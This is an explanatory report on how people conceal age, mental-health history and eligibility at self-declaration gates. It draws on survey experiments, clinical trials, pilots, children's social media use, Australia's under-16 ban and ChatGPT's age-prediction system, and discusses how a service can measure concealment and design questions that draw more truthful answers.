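These percentages are imprecise. A calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a range of about 6% to 37% for the true value behind the 22.8%, and the true value behind the 10.9% could, on its own, be zero. It's much more certain that some people lied, because the groups with opposite rules differed by 15 to 21 points at each level of payment, when honest answers would have made them match. If people lie equally often under either rule, that gap exactly equals the share of ineligible people who lied, so "between 15% and 21%" is a fair summary of the whole experiment.

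Something other than lying could have produced the gap. Fernandez Lynch and colleagues consider whether people bent their answers to help the researchers, but they know of no evidence that people are eager to join unpaid studies they don't qualify for. It is harder to rule out that some people clicked the link, read that they were ineligible and closed the page. Eligible people would then be overrepresented among the respondents, and the formula would count those who left as liars. About 40% of those invited never responded, and the researchers did not compare them with those who did, so people leaving this way may have inflated the estimates somewhat.

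### Why most ineligible people told the truth

About four out of five ineligible people gave up the money, even though they had no fear of getting caught lying. If they had cared only about the money, all of them would have lied. Discomfort at lying must have held most of them back.

Around a fifth of people would lie for $5. Raising the payment to $20 produced no increase in lying, so apparently most of the others would not lie for that amount either. Fernandez Lynch and colleagues suggest that some people will not deceive at any price, while others may have "tipping points" above $20, but their data don't distinguish between these groups.

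Stakes may still affect how often people lie. Even $5 is generous for a minute's work, so the experiment didn't test a very small payment. It could also have missed a moderate effect, because if lying among ineligible people had risen by ten percentage points, the reported vaccination rate would have moved by only about five, which is within each group's margin of error. In an earlier study summarised by Fernandez Lynch and colleagues, Bentley and Thacker asked pharmacy students about imaginary clinical trials and found that higher payments might make them more willing to conceal activities the trial prohibited. Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, consider it unsettled whether smaller payments would reduce deception.

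If most people will either lie for very little or not lie at all, making the restricted version of a product slightly less restrictive will do little to make users answer honestly. The experiment didn't test whether a restricted version that gives users something they want would do more, because ineligible people who told the truth left with nothing.

Respondents who qualified, or claimed to, then answered three questions about childhood vaccines, which tested whether liars would keep lying by giving the opinions they imagined a vaccinated (or unvaccinated) person would hold. Average attitudes did not differ significantly from those in the control group. With only three questions this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that people lie once to get in and then behave as they normally would.

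### Measuring evasion of a service's own gate

An AI service could use the same comparison on its own users. It would ask a randomly chosen group of new users about the attribute at a point where the answer changes nothing, and tell them so. Everyone else would meet the gate as usual. Suppose 20% of the first group say they are under 18, but only 8% of the users at the gate do (invented figures). Then 12 out of every 20 minors at the gate are hiding their age:

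(20 − 8) / 20 = 60%

The service still can't tell which users lied, but it knows roughly how many did.

With 1,000 users in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 60% would run from about 49% to 69%, which is precise enough for most decisions. Rare attributes require much larger samples. If 2% of users have had a psychotic episode and half of them conceal it, the results from groups of 1,000 would be consistent with anything from none of them concealing it to about three-quarters doing so. The service would need tens of thousands of users in each group for a useful estimate.

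Some practical problems remain:

- Users in the neutral group have to believe that nothing depends on their answer. A fifteen-year-old who has been typing the same false birth year into websites since primary school may do so again out of habit.
- People who are ashamed of a past crisis may deny it in both groups. The comparison captures only the extra concealment that the gate causes, so it will understate the total.
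- Some honest users will leave when they see the gate's question. The service needs to count everyone who saw the question, including those who never answered, or it will mistake their departure for lying.
- If the neutral group gets the full product, the service is letting in the very users it means to restrict. Giving everyone in that group the restricted version for the first few days, whatever they answer, avoids this.

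The method's results also apply only to the rule and the users that the service tested. Users may answer far more honestly in a gate's first month, when few people understand it, than a year later, so a single measurement soon goes out of date.

### Clinical trials and repeat volunteers

Clinical trials exclude some people for their own safety and often pay much more than surveys do. Devine and colleagues surveyed people who had taken part in at least two studies in the past year, most often trials of medicines. According to Fernandez Lynch and colleagues' summary, many admitted to having deceived researchers about their eligibility at some point, and the deception was significantly correlated with monetary reward. Al and colleagues cite the same survey when they say that volunteers may hide information such as their medical history, the drugs they are taking and their participation in other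 trials.

The correlation with money does not necessarily contradict the vaccine experiment, because Devine and colleagues did not assign payments at random. People who need money badly may both seek out well-paid trials and be readier to lie. The two studies' figures are also not interchangeable, because Devine's respondents were experienced volunteers reporting on a lifetime of studies, and someone who lied once in thirty trials counts as having deceived.

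*Stories like ours continue* (Sambath and Kosalram, 2025) describes what people do when the payment is substantial. It draws on interviews with three men in rural Telangana, South India, who had each been in roughly 19 to 28 trials before giving them up, and with three relatives of volunteers. A trial lasting about a week paid 20,000 to 25,000 rupees. One volunteer's widow put her family's monthly income at 8,000 rupees.

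One man was over 50 when he joined a study that only accepted people under 45. The identity documents he submitted gave his age as 39, and the deception was discovered only after the media reported his death. Another man, who had recurring headaches and mild hypertension, hid them at screening and told the staff that he took no medication, drank no alcohol and did not smoke. "I pass the test," he said. He had also taken iron tablets for a few weeks beforehand so that a low blood count would not disqualify him.

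So a determined applicant may tamper with the evidence as well as the answer. The interviews can't be used to estimate how common this is, because Sambath and Kosalram found their six interviewees through one another and sought people who had volunteered repeatedly. Not everyone will take such risks. Fernandez Lynch and colleagues describe interviews in which McManus and Fisher found healthy volunteers who might give up part of their payment rather than hide a symptom they thought endangered them or the research.

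The share of qualifying answers that are false also depends on how many people truly qualify. Chandler and Paolacci ran experiments on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and subtitled their paper "When most prescreening responses are honest but most study participants are impostors". Suppose a service offers an AI therapy tool only to people who say they have a certain diagnosis, and 20 of 1,000 applicants have it. If the other 980 lie at a rate of 10.5%, the lowest in the vaccine experiment, 103 impostors get in alongside the 20 patients. That means 84% of the people admitted don't have the diagnosis, even though almost 90% of the applicants without it answered honestly.

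A gate meant to exclude people with a rare attribute can fail completely without the service noticing. If 20 of 1,000 users have had a psychotic episode and all 20 deny it, the gate admits all 1,000 users, and 98% of them are still eligible.

### Pilots and their medical certificates

Airline pilots need a medical certificate to fly, and they can lose it, and their income, because of a psychological problem. In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, a survey of 1,220 pilots, 28.3% did not want to disclose psychological symptoms to their medical examiner for fear of losing their certificate. If a procedure guaranteed no effect on their career, 54.0% were willing to report their symptoms.

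These are statements about willingness, and most of the pilots probably had no serious symptoms to report. Only 9.6% had a psychiatric history, and 2.7% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The 28.3% is the share of pilots who feel an incentive to conceal. Among pilots with a condition, the share who have actually concealed something could be higher or lower. Even with the guarantee, nearly half of the pilots did not say they would report symptoms, which suggests that they worry about more than losing their jobs.

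*Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a review of the research, reports that pilots may also keep quiet about psychological difficulties because they see them as a sign of personal inadequacy, in an occupation that prizes self-reliance. The review puts the prevalence of major depression among pilots at 1.9% to 12.6%, close to that of the general population, but describes disclosure as disproportionately low.

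Accident investigators can compare a dead pilot's medical records and toxicology results with what the pilot had reported, so their evidence doesn't depend on pilots admitting to false answers. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* used this approach for fatal accidents in US general aviation (private flying and most other flights outside the airlines). It estimated that at least 5% of the fatal accidents in 2015 were linked to health issues the pilot had not reported. This figure is a share of accidents and doesn't measure how many pilots conceal a condition and land safely.

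Pilots face a far more serious penalty for lying than someone filling in an online form. They hold a licence in their own name, a doctor examines them, and a crash could kill them. Many are still reluctant to tell the truth, which suggests that threatening punishment won't be enough when people stand to lose something valuable and can easily hide the condition.

### Children's false ages on social media

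Social media is the closest precedent for an AI service that asks users to enter their date of birth. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), asked social media companies how they enforced their minimum ages and found that, until recently, most platforms had only asked children to state their own age at sign-up.

The UK's communications regulator has measured the results in a series of surveys. For Ofcom's *Children’s User Age Wave 3*, YouGov questioned 1,709 social media users aged 8 to 17 in August 2024. It could estimate a "user age", the age a platform believes a child to be, for 1,476 of them, all of whom had a profile of their own:

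| Real age | User age of 16 or over | User age of 18 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 | 34% | 17% |
| 13 to 15 | 40% | 26% |
| 16 to 17 | (not a false age for this group) | 28% |
| All 8 to 17 | 51% | 22% |

Some of the children with an adult user age had not claimed to be adults. User ages go up by a year every year, so an eight-year-old who claims to be 13 to join a platform will have a user age of 18 at the real age of 13. An AI service that admits people at 13 and unlocks more at 18 would have the same problem, and would not catch it unless it asked users their age again.

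About a fifth of the children did not know what age they had entered, so the researchers estimated it by assuming they had claimed to be 13 when they joined and adding the time since then. If a child had different user ages on several platforms, the researchers counted the oldest. The overall figure of 22% is therefore higher than the figures for nearly every individual platform, which ranged from 10% on Pinterest to 21% on Facebook and X. Ofcom describes its estimates as minimums, partly because some children won't admit to using a platform under age.

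Children took the survey through a parent's account, which probably made them less likely to answer honestly. The next wave, in early 2025, kept the same core design, and its questionnaire included the reminder that "you won't get in trouble for answering truthfully". Memory was also a problem, as 15% of respondents did not know whether they had changed the date of birth on a profile, according to Ofcom's *Children’s Online User Ages Wave 4 Quantitative Research Study Technical Report*.

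People still cite a larger number from Ofcom's 2022 pilot, which found that a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a profile had an adult user age. The pilot did not account for children who had changed their date of birth after signing up, and Ofcom does not consider it comparable with the later surveys. The drop from a third to 22% is therefore not evidence that children have become more honest.

None of this gives the share of minors who lie when a gate asks their age, because a child who typed a true birth date and was turned away has no profile and so isn't counted in the 22%. For the youngest children, having a profile at all is a better indicator. Most of the platforms require users to be 13, so a ten-year-old's profile must almost always have a false date of birth. Ofcom's *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022) reports that 60% of the 8- to 12-year-olds who used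 the large platforms had their own profile, about three times the rate of lying in the vaccine experiment. This is still an imperfect measure of evasion, because it leaves out children who stayed away altogether and because a parent may have typed the date.

### Australia after the ban

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. It sets no penalty for the children or their parents. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, shortly before the law took effect and about three months afterwards. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, so about four children had an account afterwards for every five who had one before.

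The main reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age (50.2%), while 18.2% said it had estimated their age wrongly. An overlapping group had lied by listing their age as 16 or above (37.1%, apparently of those who still had accounts). Parental help and software that disguises a user's location were less common. eSafety points out that children have little need for workarounds when it's so easy to keep an account.

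Biometric Update's *Survey shows social media firms ignoring Australia’s minimum age law* describes a YouGov survey of 1,500 Australians aged 13 to 15, carried out for a television programme. It reports that most had got around age checks by lying about their age. This suggests a larger role for lying than eSafety's survey does, but the two are compatible if YouGov's figure leaves out children who never faced a check. YouGov also surveyed only teenagers, who had more to lose than the ten-year-olds in eSafety's sample.

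The Australian results suggest that not all users who get past an age rule have lied. If a platform never asks existing users their age again, it gets no new information from them, and better incentives for honesty would not change that.

British researchers may not be able to repeat the earlier measurements. Ofcom cancelled the next survey in its series, *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*, because changes online and its new child-protection codes had made the method unworkable. Platforms increasingly use age checks other than self-declaration. Among children with a social media profile who recalled having to prove their age, the share who had encountered such checks rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). Ofcom thinks few children get around these newer checks, but it warns that children may not report everything.

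There appears to be no comparable figure for how many children give AI chatbot companies a false date of birth. Ofcom's surveys asked about ten social media and video platforms, and the Australian law covers the same kind of service. Yet 56% of UK children aged 8 to 17 use AI, according to an Ofcom study described in PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*.

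### Which settings an AI service resembles

| Setting | What a truthful answer costs | What a false answer takes | Risk of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid vaccine survey | $5 to $20 | One click | None |
| Clinical trials in South India | Two or three months' income | Lies, and sometimes false documents or iron tablets | Moderate, with a danger to health |
| Pilots' medical examinations | Possibly a career | Keeping quiet in front of a doctor | Moderate, with a danger to life |
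| Children's social media | Contact with friends, entertainment | A false birth year | Very low until recently |

An age gate on a chatbot is most like one on social media. The same children enter the same false birth year, and the most they risk is losing the account. Lying to any particular chatbot should be a little less tempting, because a child who is refused can try another, whereas a platform where all their friends are is hard to replace. Even so, a designer who relies on self-declaration should expect a rate of false answers nearer to the 60% of young children who have their own profiles than to the roughly 20% of adults who lied about a flu vaccine.

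None of these settings closely matches a gate on crisis history. Flu vaccination carries little shame, and children's ages carry none. The pilots hide a similar kind of fact, but they have much more to lose than a chatbot user and are more likely to be caught. A better starting point may be the clinical finding that about half of people with suicidal thoughts deny them in interviews. A gate would give those people another reason to deny them, since admitting them would mean losing access. But people sometimes admit things on a screen that they would deny to a clinician, so the share who would deny them to a chatbot could be higher or lower than half.

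## How to ask so that more people answer truthfully

A designer can choose who asks the question, who can trace the answer back to the user, how much users know about the rule and what a truthful answer leads to, but can't change how much users dislike lying. Researchers have studied each of these choices, mostly in settings where nobody lost access to a service by answering truthfully, so a method that worked there may fail when a truthful answer can lead to a refusal.

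### Who or what asks

Patients may confide more readily in someone with less power over them. Bloch-Elkouby, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues compared what 780 psychiatric outpatients in New York told a clinician with what they told a research assistant, typically a psychology student, up to two weeks later (*Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent?*). Of these patients, 97 disclosed suicidal intent to the assistant and 60 to the clinician, including 16 who told both.

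Suicidal intent is narrower than suicidal thoughts, because it requires meaning to some degree to act on them. The comparison also has weaknesses. The assistant always asked second, by which time patients may have felt more at ease or changed their minds. The clinicians and assistants recorded intent with different questions, and most of the clinicians were trainees. Fear of clinicians also can't explain why 44 patients reported intent to the clinician but not to the assistant, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the different wording and the passage of time.

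Asking by computer removes the human listener. An earlier meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler found that people disclose more personal information to computers than through traditional methods, especially about illegal or stigmatised behaviour. The review *Information and communication technology-based interventions for suicide prevention implemented in clinical settings* describes a 1989 study in which patients seemed willing to tell a computer things they might not tell their clinician.

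Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, in *It's Only a Computer*, tested whether people's willingness to disclose depends on who they think is listening. Participants talked to an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some of them that software controlled it and others that a person in the next room did, regardless of which was true. Those who believed they were talking to software reported less reluctance to disclose and less effort to make a good impression. Who really controlled the interviewer made no difference to either. These were self-reports, and the experiment didn't check whether participants' answers to the interviewer were true.

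In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (2017), Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues used a similar virtual interviewer to ask 24 soldiers back from Afghanistan about three symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The soldiers reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, which went on their military records, 0.33 on an anonymised form and 0.79 to the interviewer. However, the interviewer's questions were more open-ended than those on the forms.

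A second study, of 126 serving soldiers and veterans, used the interviewer's exact wording on the anonymised form. The gap was smaller, at 1.05 symptoms against 1.21, and could plausibly be due to chance. It was clearer among the half with milder symptoms (0.17 against 0.53). Everyone completed the anonymised form before the interview, so being asked a second time may have contributed to the gap.

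These results don't settle how frank people are with today's AI chatbots. The virtual interviewers followed a set structure, and the soldiers' interviews did not go on their military records. A modern chatbot can respond to almost anything a user says, which may build more trust, but the company that runs it may store the conversation under the user's account. The Sona study doesn't settle this either, because it didn't compare the chatbot with another way of asking the same questions.

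Weisband and Kiesler, as quoted by Gratch and colleagues, attribute people's greater openness with computers partly to "the impression that responses 'disappear' into the computer". A user who answers yes at an access check and immediately loses access can see that the response has not disappeared. People may still not answer a computer honestly when the answer has consequences. Soldiers reported far fewer problems on the US Army's official post-deployment health check than they did anonymously, even though the official check was computer-based, according to Fox News' *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops*.

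### Whether anyone can trace the answer

The Army comparison comes from Warner and colleagues. They asked 2,500 members of a brigade about to leave Iraq to complete an anonymous survey as well as the official health check, and 1,712 did so. Both used the same mental health questions. Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* gives the results:

| Problem reported | Official check | Anonymous survey | Ratio |
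|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.9 |
| Depression or PTSD | 4.2% | 12.1% | 2.9 |
| Concern about family conflict | 5.4% | 8.6% | 1.6 |

The anonymous survey was voluntary, so soldiers with symptoms may have been more willing to take part. Lucas and colleagues point out that Warner's team compared these volunteers with the larger group of 3,502 who took the official check. But the difference between the groups can't explain the whole gap in reported suicidal thoughts. Even if no soldiers outside the survey had such thoughts, the roughly 80 who reported them anonymously would make up 2.3% of the 3,502, almost twice the official figure.

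When answers are anonymous, no one can connect an answer to a name or act on what that person said. Two other military studies help separate these two effects.

Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, alternately gave British personnel in Iraq named and anonymous questionnaires. They promised everyone that their answers would stay confidential and would not lead to a referral. Symptoms of common mental disorders were slightly more frequent on the anonymous version (22.9% against 18.1%), but the difference could be due to chance. Probable PTSD was also more frequent (4.8% against 1.7%), but these percentages represent only 15 people and five people. Having to give a name may discourage some disclosure even when disclosure has no consequences.

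*The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015) varied the consequences of answering instead. In the study, 789 members of the US National Guard completed two measures of current suicidal thoughts, knowing that only one could lead to a referral to military mental health staff. About a third fewer reported suicidal thoughts when a referral was possible (6.0%, compared with 9.4%).

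Of those who reported suicidal thoughts on the measure that could not lead to a referral, 61.5% denied them on the measure that could. This does not mean that all of them were concealing their thoughts, because 39.0% of those who reported such thoughts when a referral could follow denied them when it could not. Fear of a referral can't explain that second group, so some people must have answered inconsistently for other reasons. The overall drop in reporting, about a third, is a better guide to concealment, although the study did not vary the order of the two measures.

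A gate can't offer the same anonymity as a survey. A company can learn from an anonymous survey that 5% of its users have had suicidal thoughts, but to restrict those users, a gate must connect each answer to an account, or at least to the person currently using the service. A British military medical officer quoted in *Medical and Welfare Officers beliefs about post-deployment screening for mental health disorders* made a similar point about screening: "somebody will have to get the results".

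An AI service can still restrict access without knowing users' names. *The Airman's Edge Project*, a suicide prevention study in the US Air Force, had participants create codes from their answers to personal questions, so that researchers could connect each person's surveys over time without identifying them. An AI service could let people open accounts without real names, or delete their answers and keep only the resulting access setting. This might reassure someone who fears that an employer or relative will find out what they answered. It wouldn't give someone who wants full access a reason to answer truthfully, since they would still lose that access by answering yes.

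### Whether users can see the rule

Researchers who recruit online often try to keep applicants from working out which answers will get them in. Prescott, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Reaching Adolescent Gay, Bisexual, and Queer Men Online*, describe how they did this for an HIV prevention programme for 14- to 18-year-olds:

1. They left the eligibility criteria and the payment out of the study description.
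2. They put other questions among those that decided eligibility, such as how the applicant had found the website.
3. They asked the eligibility questions again by telephone and compared the answers.
4. They queried contradictions about stable facts such as age, but not about things that can change, such as sexual identity.

The first two steps take away the reason to lie, because applicants don't know which lie would help. Applicants in the flu vaccine experiment did know. Repeating a question instead catches people who have forgotten their first answer. This could help with age, because some children in Ofcom's survey didn't know what age they had given. But a child who always uses the same false birth year would pass. Repeated questions are even less useful for suicidal thoughts, which come and go.

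Another precaution is not to tell people why they failed. Kezbers, Robertson and colleagues (2025) withheld the reason in a smartphone study that paid up to $152, described in *Detecting Deception and Ensuring Data Integrity*. Of the 1,928 screening forms that appeared eligible, they flagged 501 (26%) as possibly deceptive, 60% of them because someone had completed more than one form. Some of these repeats may have been innocent, but designers should expect people to try again when they aren't told why they were refused. Neither research team compared its precautions with a version without them, so it isn't clear how many false answers they prevented.

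Secrecy also gets harder to keep over time. Kezbers and colleagues report that in Devine's survey of repeat volunteers, 75% had concealed something to avoid exclusion and 25% had invented something to get in. Some described "research kingpins" who traded information about getting into studies. A study can stop recruiting after a few hundred participants, before much of this information spreads, but an AI service's gate may run for years and affect millions of people. A single accurate post about the gate can be enough to end the secrecy.

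Users can work out the rule without a leak by seeing when they are restricted. Suppose one of ten yes-or-no answers triggers the restriction. By opening new accounts and changing half of the remaining suspect answers each time, a user can identify the right one in at most four attempts. Most people would guess sooner, since a question about psychiatric hospitals stands out among questions about hobbies. Limiting repeat sign-ups slows this down, but people can still tell one another which answer triggers the restriction.

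Hiding the rule is also less than candid with users. Someone might report a psychotic episode because they think the service will adapt its replies, then lose access because of their answer. They gave sensitive health information without knowing what the company would do with it, and may be less willing to disclose it again, perhaps even to a doctor. A service can reasonably leave out "you must be 18" above a date-of-birth box, but hiding why it asks about someone's psychiatric history is much harder to justify.

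### What a truthful answer leads to

The most relevant evidence on consequences comes from Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*. They recruited people who had recently had suicidal thoughts and surveyed them by smartphone three times a day for 30 days. Participants rated their thoughts from 1 to 5. If they rated thoughts of killing themselves 3 or higher, a researcher tried to phone them within 12 hours. The researchers explained this procedure beforehand.

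Of the 81 participants who remembered having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 48 (59%) said they had understated or hidden them at least once. Among those who had considered doing so, 70% to 80% said they didn't want the researchers to contact them. About half feared a visit from the emergency services, and roughly a third feared involuntary hospitalisation. Yet none of the 78 completed check-ins led to police involvement or a hospital admission.

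Every participant faced the same procedure, so the study can't show how many would have hidden their suicidal thoughts without it. But it shows that explaining a procedure clearly is not enough when people dislike even its mildest consequence. It also shows a weakness of numerical cut-offs. A participant who wanted to avoid the call could enter a 2 instead of a 3 and still admit to some suicidal thoughts.

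Forty-three participants suggested what would have made them comfortable reporting their thoughts. Twenty-three said they would be fully comfortable only if certain safety procedures were removed or made optional. Three others were reassured that the team would check in, and seven said that information about sources of help encouraged honesty. Making help optional could suit both groups.

For an AI service, the main choices look like this:

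| Response to a truthful "yes" | Remaining reason to conceal | What the service can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse access | Losing the whole service | Exclusion of those who admit the attribute |
| Notify a named contact | Fear of that person's reaction | A message, if the user has named someone |
| Offer a safety setting | Embarrassment, worry about stored data | Only what the user accepts |
| Offer better support | Embarrassment, dislike of being contacted | Nothing, unless the support is compulsory |

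If the setting is optional, users who answer truthfully lose no access, so *v*, the value of lost access in the earlier model of concealment, is zero. Users may still conceal things out of shame or a wish for privacy, but the gate no longer gives them another reason to.

A user might welcome a message to a named contact who is a sister but dread one to a parent, so it matters who chooses the contact and whether the user can see what the message would contain. Better support, such as free counselling sessions, can also attract false claims.

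### Turning a blocking question into an offer

Suppose a service asks at sign-up, "Have you ever had a psychotic episode?" and refuses everyone who says yes. It could instead show every new user this:

> Some people find that long chatbot conversations affect their sleep or mood. Would you like to turn on any of these?
>
> - A limit of one hour per session
> - No conversations after midnight
> - Crisis contacts always on screen
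>
> You don't have to give a reason, and your choice won't affect your access to anything else.

The new question doesn't ask about psychosis, so a user with a history of it can get some protection without disclosing it, and the company avoids collecting a psychiatric history. People who stay up too late can also get some protection.

In return, the service gives up the power to keep anyone out. It can't make a person with a history of psychosis accept a limit, and it won't know how many of them declined. People who don't realise that their beliefs are delusional may see no reason to accept one.

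Whether the offer protects more people than the gate depends on how many accept it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 users have had a psychotic episode and half of them would answer the original gate's question falsely. The gate excludes ten and gives the other ten full access with no protection. If 30% of the 20 accept the offer, it protects only six. It reaches more of them than the gate only if more than half accept. However, the ten whom the gate excludes are not necessarily safer, because they may move to another chatbot that has no protections.

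Few users may accept an optional session limit. Only four of the 94 people in Knorr and Ammerman's follow-up survey chose on their own to use crisis resources during the month, although the app reminded participants about them. But calling a crisis line is a much bigger step than ticking a box, so this is weak evidence of how many would accept a session limit. A service could turn the limit on for everyone and let users turn it off, which would also cover those who never look at their settings.

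It could also let users choose a limit that takes 24 hours to remove, so that someone who is well could restrict themselves in advance of a bad night. This would restore a little enforcement, but only for people who agreed to it, and the delay might deter some from agreeing.

If the law requires a service to keep out everyone under 16, the service can't rely on offers, because an offer leaves the choice to the 15-year-old.

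## Inferring a lasting attribute from conversation and account behaviour

A service that must restrict minors whatever they say about themselves can try to infer their age from how they use the product. Typing a false birth year is not enough to defeat this method, known as age inference. The main example is ChatGPT, where OpenAI calls it age prediction. OpenAI announced the plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) and began using the system on its consumer plans in January 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since August 2026, users who are predicted to be under 18 or who give their age as 13 to 17 have been placed in a restricted version called ChatGPT for Teens.

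### From signals to a label

The system uses signals, which are facts about an account that differ on average between minors and adults. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists how long the account has existed, the times of day its owner is active, usage patterns over time and the age the user stated. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. Because the stated age is just one of these signals, the system can override it.

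OpenAI has disclosed little about how it combines these signals. In the general method, each signal raises or lowers the odds that the user is a minor, depending on how common it is among minors compared with adults.

1. Suppose one user in ten is a minor. Before any signals, the odds are 1 to 9, or 0.11.
2. The user has typed an adult's birth date. Nearly all adults do this, and suppose a third of minors do too. The odds fall to a third of what they were, 0.037, which is a probability of about 4%.
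3. The account goes quiet during school hours, a pattern twice as common among minors. The odds double to 0.074.
4. The user keeps asking about middle-school homework, which is six times as common among minors. The odds rise to 0.44, a probability of 31%.

Multiplying the odds like this treats the signals as unrelated within each age group, which they aren't. A schoolteacher is also inactive during school hours and asks about middle-school homework. A system that counts both signals in full will overestimate the probability that the teacher is a child.

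The service then needs a threshold, the score above which it restricts an account. Let *p* be the probability that the user is a minor, *M* the harm of giving a minor the full product, and *F* the harm of restricting an adult by mistake. Restricting does less harm on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or in other words when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If *M* is four times *F*, the threshold is 20%, and the service should restrict the account in the example even though its owner is probably an adult. So some adults will end up in the teen version even if the system works as intended. A quick way to appeal makes these mistakes less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold, and a lower threshold means more adults are restricted by mistake.

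OpenAI says in both announcements that it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. Taken literally, that would put almost every new account in the teen version, since a new account has no history. In the example, though, a new user who types an adult's birth date has only a 4% chance of being a minor, far below the threshold. A service that relies on the score alone will therefore give that user the adult version immediately, even if the user is 13.

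OpenAI also updates its predictions, so an account can move into the teen version after a long time in the adult one. The owner then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Each new prediction gives the system another chance to catch a minor, but also to misjudge an adult. If accounts were scored monthly and each score had an independent 1% chance of wrongly moving an adult, about 11% of adults would be moved at least once in a year. The true share would be lower because the same person's scores will be similar from month to month.

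An adult placed in the teen version can appeal by showing a selfie or an identity document to an outside company. In January, OpenAI promised that such users would "always have a fast, simple way" to do this. Its help page says that adults moved to the teen version by an updated prediction can verify their age at any time, but that the option isn't available on every account.

### How often the prediction is wrong

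The best-known error rate comes from a Wall Street Journal story. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which summarises the story, says OpenAI's system was at one point classing minors as adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof. About 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT every week, so a 12% error rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version.

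The meaning of the 12% figure depends on which minors it covers, which is unclear from Engadget's summary. If it covers all of them, it includes the many who typed their true birth date, and any sensible system should get those right. The important number is the error rate among minors who claimed to be adults. In Ofcom's survey of social media, 22% of children had an adult user age. If the same were true of ChatGPT's minors, and the system correctly classed all the others, more than half of the minors with a false adult age (12 out of 22) would have got through. If the 12% instead covers only minors who had claimed to be adults, the system is catching 88% of them, which would be impressive.

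The figure also gives only half of the system's accuracy. It implies a sensitivity of 88%, but mistakes about adults matter just as much, because there are so many more adults. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users. Taking 100 million of them as minors and 900 million as adults, three invented specificities give very different results:

| Specificity | Minors restricted | Adults restricted by mistake | Share of restricted users who are minors |
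|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88 million | 9 million | 91% |
| 95% | 88 million | 45 million | 66% |
| 88% | 88 million | 108 million | 45% |

Some adults have been restricted. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whom the system tagged as teenagers and who worried that proving their age would invade their privacy. But we can't tell from complaints which row of the table is closest to the truth. Complaints also give a lopsided view of the errors, because an adult in the teen version has more reason to report the mistake than a 15-year-old in the adult version.

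Appeals have the same bias. Suppose the system moves 1,000 accounts into the teen version and 300 of the owners then prove they are adults. At least 30% of the moves were wrong, but the other 700 accounts belong to an unknown mixture of minors and of adults who didn't bother to appeal or didn't want to show their face. Appeals also provide no information about the minors the system missed.

To measure those, OpenAI would have to establish the true ages of a random sample of users, including some it had classed as adults. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer error rate than the Journal's. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media and technology for families, complains in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI hasn't released the safety data on individual features that outsiders would need to check its claims.

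### The adult mode that never arrived

The 12% figure attracted attention because OpenAI planned to use the prediction to restrict erotica on ChatGPT to adults, a feature its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in October 2025. According to Engadget, the company's council of eight outside wellbeing experts reportedly warned against the plan unanimously, partly because minors would almost certainly find ways to get access.

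OpenAI delayed the feature more than once, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). It still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

With an adult mode, the prediction would have needed to be more accurate. Letting a 14-year-old into today's adult version does some harm, because that version has weaker limits on content such as violent role play and depictions of self-harm. Letting the same child into a version that also writes erotica would do more harm, so *M* rises. The service should then lower its threshold, but that would put more of the adults the mode was meant for in the teen version. It could avoid this only by making the prediction more accurate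 or by asking everyone who wants erotica for proof of age.

### Testing the prediction from outside

Testers for Common Sense Media carried out the most direct outside test of OpenAI's system after ChatGPT for Teens launched. They opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and used them as a young teenager might. Over seven days they entered about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school coursework and needing their parents' permission. Eventually they said explicitly that they were 13.

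None of the accounts moved to the teen version. ChatGPT's replies reflected the stated age, and some correctly gave it as 13, but the accounts' classification and safeguards stayed the same. Common Sense Media points out that this could mislead parents, who may see a reply suited to a 13-year-old and assume the protections for 13-year-olds are on.

If these accounts had been a random sample of minors, and the system missed only 12% of minors, then even three misses in a row would happen less than once in 500 attempts. So something about the accounts must have made them harder to catch than that figure suggests. There are several candidates:

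- A week may be too short. Two of OpenAI's signals, account age and usage patterns over time, need a history to work with.
- The testers were adults imitating children. Their topics were childlike, but their other habits may not have been. Few 13-year-olds enter a thousand prompts in a week.
- Minors who claim to be adults may be much harder to catch than minors in general, which is what one would expect if the 12% included those who had given their true age.
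- The system may not have been scoring these accounts at all. Common Sense Media asks OpenAI to clarify which accounts are subject to prediction and how quickly the protections should come on.

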